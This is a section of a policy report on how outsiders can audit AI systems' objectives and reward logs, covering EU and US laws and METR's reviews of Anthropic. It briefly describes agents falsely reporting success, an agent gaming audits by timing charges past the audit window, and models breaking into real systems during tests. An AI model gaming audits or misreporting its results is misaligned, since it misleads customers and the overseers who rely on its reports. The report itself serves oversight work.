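The auditor must get the expected error rate from a source outside the company. If the company can persuade the auditor that a 15% mismatch rate is normal, 19 mismatches out of 127 will look like ordinary error. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company with this influence can hide its manipulation completely, and they compare the rule against such influence to the independence of financial auditors.

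Their experiment concerned fairness in a simple decision model, but the approach also applies to an agent's reward records. The bank knows which tasks it sent, so an auditor could choose cases from its list and ask the developer for the matching records, which would reveal any missing tasks. The bank's customers have their own copies of the conversations, which the auditor could compare with the stored versions to find changes. Nobody outside the developer has a copy of the rewards, so the developer should deposit a signed or hash-chained log with a third party before anyone knows the outcomes or which cases the auditor will choose. The auditor could then run the judge again on some of the conversations to check whether the logged scores were genuine.

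## What existing laws and agreements let outsiders see

The bank in the cancellation example has its own payment records, but like any outsider, it needs a law or contract to force the agent's developer to hand over rewards or logs. How much that law or contract helps outsiders find a wrong objective depends on who gets access and whether they learn what the objective is, can link outputs to later outcomes, and may publish their findings.

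### Platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders the broadest legal right of this kind. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Public authorities and "vetted" researchers can get data from these companies (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*). The research must concern either systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or users' well-being, or what platforms do about those risks.

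One part of the article covers data that anyone can see, such as public posts. Vetted researchers can request much more, including personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. Facebook's internal surveys about its 2018 ranking change became public through a leak, but a vetted researcher could now request similar records about European users.

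The European Commission adopted the detailed rules, known as a delegated act, on 2 July 2025. They took effect on 29 October. The procedure is:

1. Researchers first check whether public data would meet their needs, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish media regulator's guidance, requires.
2. If it would not, they apply through an EU portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision.
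3. The coordinator checks that the applicants belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding, can protect the data and need what they are asking for.
4. If satisfied, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

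Researchers must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. These conditions suit universities and non-profit research groups better than journalists or patients. UKE's *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data*, a notice from Poland's communications regulator, stresses independent scientific institutions with no commercial ties. A newsroom like ProPublica, or a patient group like the one that noticed the five-year cap, would probably need an academic partner.

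Recommendation histories record what a platform showed people, but not whether they were glad to have seen it. To link the two, researchers would have to survey the same users with their consent, or obtain the results of surveys the platform had already run. The law makes such a study possible but doesn't guarantee that the outcome data exist.

The vetted route is still new. When the rules took effect, coordinators were only beginning to assess the first applications, according to a regulators' statement published that day by Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator. The older right to public data has caused more open conflict. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that in the first year of that right, researchers faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. Two months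 later it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Vetting takes the choice of researchers away from the platform. Leaving that choice to Meta had been a weakness of the 2020 election studies. The vetting work is concentrated in Ireland, because most of the largest platforms have their EU base there. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) concluded that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered effective research. Article 40 places no duties on companies that offer AI agents outside the large platforms and search engines.

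### The EU AI Act's duties on providers

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of system, but most of the information goes to regulators. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. Providers must state in technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for. A regulator who read such documentation for the US health risk score would have learned that the score predicted spending. The public gets only a short entry in an EU database describing the system's purpose and basic logic.

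High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems generally have to keep these logs for at least six months, which is too short to detect several of the errors in this reference. The health risk score made predictions about the following year, so a company could lawfully delete its logs before the outcomes existed. The law also doesn't require logs to include later outcomes, which are part of the minimum record for checking a reward.

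Providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, which the provider states. If that purpose is to forecast costs, a provider could monitor the model diligently and find nothing wrong. This post-market monitoring also gives outsiders no access to the data.

Serious incidents must be reported to a national authority, usually within 15 days and sooner after a death. These incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination caused by a wrong target might qualify, but each person affected may see only an ordinary refusal, so someone has to compare many cases to discover the incident.

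The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reports that a political agreement postponed them while officials finish standards and guidance. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but again have no general duty to show outsiders their records.

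### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish a summary of a bias audit of automated tools that substantially help them decide whom to hire or promote. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the main duties as an annual bias audit by an independent auditor, public posting of the audit, and notice to candidates.

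For each sex and racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

The calculation doesn't use any data on how well the selected people did the job. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, and the employer hires them all. The impact ratio for women is 36% / 40% = 0.9. A year later, 32 of the men (80%) and 18 of the women (50%) are doing the job well. The tool may be choosing the wrong women, or the employer may be treating them worse after hiring, but the published ratio would be 0.9 in either case. A tool that chose people at random would have an expected ratio of 1.

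New York's formula would have wrongly identified White patients as the group disadvantaged by the US health risk score. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, so White patients' impact ratio would have been 0.63.

Auditors could ask employers for later performance reviews, but these exist only for people who were hired, and they may be biased too. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose checking earlier, with an audit that establishes who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, which proxies the system uses and why those proxies represent the real goal. They warn that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective.

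Even the limited duty has been hard to enforce. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, but the city had found one.

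These were potential violations, and they concerned compliance with the law rather than bias in the tools. They still show a practical weakness, which is that applicants often don't know an employer has used a tool and so have no reason to complain. The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which could look at what happens after selection.

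### US rules on clinical tools and frontier models

A federal rule finalised at the end of 2023 dealt more directly with disclosing the objective of clinical prediction tools. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health records software have had to give users a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's output, its intended use, the data behind it, and any tests of its validity and fairness on outside data. A hospital could use these facts to see whether a "risk score" predicted illness or cost.

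The information goes to the software's users, not to patients or independent researchers. But hospitals already hold the scores and medical records, so they can link the two themselves. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. Without them, a hospital would have to write the same demands into its contracts, which is easier for a large hospital group than for a small clinic.

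State laws on the most advanced AI models focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns.

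New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide to state laws, the act sets safety and reporting requirements for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or more. They must report an incident within 72 hours. Neither state requires an outside audit.

Both laws would miss most of the errors described in the earlier sections. California defines a critical safety incident as one involving deaths, injuries, stolen model weights, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. If an agent falsely told thousands of customers that it had cancelled their subscriptions, that would not count. The state also keeps incident reports out of public records and publishes only anonymised summaries. Federal law could still override these rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a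 leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced significant parts of state law.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A company can give outsiders access that no law requires. Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For the first report, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. For a report on sabotage, METR (2026) received passages that Anthropic left out of the public version.

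In May 2026 METR published a review of another report, on the risk that a model could automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Because METR could see how Anthropic had reached a number from a staff survey, it caught that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but other evidence about the model's abilities supported the conclusion.

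The October 2026 review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and its feedback did not change any conclusion.

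They thought the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

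METR saw much more in a second project, which ran from August to October 2026 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measures and interviews with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

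Brinsa gives an example of how the public and private reports differ. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private report, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate but hid how close it was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

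These reviews assessed the company's arguments about catastrophic risk, and none tested whether a particular reward led to the right outcome for users. Newer terms could allow such a test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can no longer veto publication. It can redact material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

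Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models broke into real systems. Assembling transcripts for outside review by METR led staff to a set that the search had left out, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

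*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic because it has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The essay predates the October terms, which dealt with the veto but not with the power to end the arrangement. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Both involve daily access, but bank examiners have more authority because a bank can't remove them. METR's published criticisms show that it can disagree with Anthropic, but nobody outside Anthropic can compel the company to respond.

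### Protecting people who test without permission

Researchers who test a system without an agreement risk losing their accounts or being sued. Feed audits that use browser extensions need no help from the platform, but the platform can still act against the researchers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political adverts from volunteers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024. A small research group may avoid such work even if it expects to win in court.

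In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two safe harbours. The legal one would be a promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosure and privacy. The technical one would protect testers' accounts from suspension, with an independent body deciding who qualifies or hearing appeals. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and a study of whether a system's reward serves customers may not count as security research.

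Even with protection, outsiders would need somewhere to send their findings. Many companies pay for reports of security holes but have no procedure for someone who finds that an agent reports success too often. Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2025 that companies accept reports of more kinds of flaws, that reporters use a common form, and that a shared centre pass each report to every developer who may be affected. Sharing reports matters for flaws in rewards because several developers may train on the same public tasks. A faulty test in SWE-Gym, for instance, could produce wrong rewards for every model trained on it.

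A useful report about the bank's agent would give the request, date, model version, claimed result and later charge. One such report proves only that one task failed, but a hundred in which the agent's confirmation used the same wording would suggest what the reward favours. Like other complaints, flaw reports can't establish the false-pass rate, but they can help an auditor decide which tasks to sample.

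### Objections to wider access

Companies have sound reasons to restrict some of this information. Recommendation histories and chats can reveal a person's health, politics or debts. Under the DSA, an independent coordinator weighs those risks against the need for the data. Nian and colleagues hold that privacy limits how people collect, keep or redact evidence but does not justify going without an audit. For example, a bank could tell an auditor whether a charge recurred without sharing the account history.

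A company has a stronger case for trade secrecy when the evidence concerns its training methods, as METR's did. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest a confidential annex for regulators alongside a meaningful public summary. A second evaluator could also examine the same private evidence and publish only whether it agreed with the first. Publishing a false pass rate conflicts less with trade secrecy because the rate reveals nothing about training methods.

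A description of gaps in monitoring may also help an attacker, so it is reasonable to delay publishing it briefly while the company repairs them. The delay needs a fixed limit, because a company could otherwise use the security argument to postpone an embarrassing result indefinitely. Evidence that a risk score ranks patients by cost would not help an attacker, so security is not a reason to delay publishing it.

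A fixed audit fee also burdens small organisations most. Ragnedda and Ruiu would reserve their fuller test for systems that materially affect areas such as work, health, credit or policing, and would provide standard templates. New York's experience suggests that a cheap audit can be poor value if it leaves out outcomes. Checking 400 cases properly may cost more than calculating selection rates for everyone, but the results are more useful.

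A published measure can become a target. An employer could raise its impact ratio by adjusting cutoffs without choosing better candidates, and a developer could train an agent to do well on the cases auditors usually check. Fresh random samples and independent outcomes reduce this risk but can't remove it. The bank's agent might learn to delay the next charge until day 61 if auditors were known to stop looking after 60 days, so the waiting period should sometimes be longer.

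### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Do they learn the objective? | Can they link outputs to outcomes? | May they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40, vetted access | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Partly, through internal documents they request | Sometimes, if the platform has outcome data or users agree to surveys | Yes, and they must do so free of charge |
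| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027 and August 2028) | Regulators; the public sees a short database entry | Regulators do | The provider monitors performance; outsiders get no right to the data | Outsiders have no monitoring data to publish |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An independent auditor; the public sees a summary | The law does not require disclosure of the training target | No, the required audit compares selection rates | The employer must publish a summary |
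| US rule on clinical prediction tools (removal proposed in December 2025) | Users of certified health software | Yes, for tools the software company supplies | Hospitals can, using their own records | The rule creates no general right |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State officials; the public sees company frameworks and reports | No duty to disclose rewards | No | Companies publish their own documents; California keeps incident reports confidential |
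| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | Three METR reviewers, who read the internal risk report | Only as far as the report described it | No | Yes; Anthropic had a veto but did not use it |
| METR's employee-like access to Anthropic | Six METR researchers | Possibly, through internal tools and staff | Possibly, if Anthropic holds the outcome data | Yes, apart from redactions in set categories |
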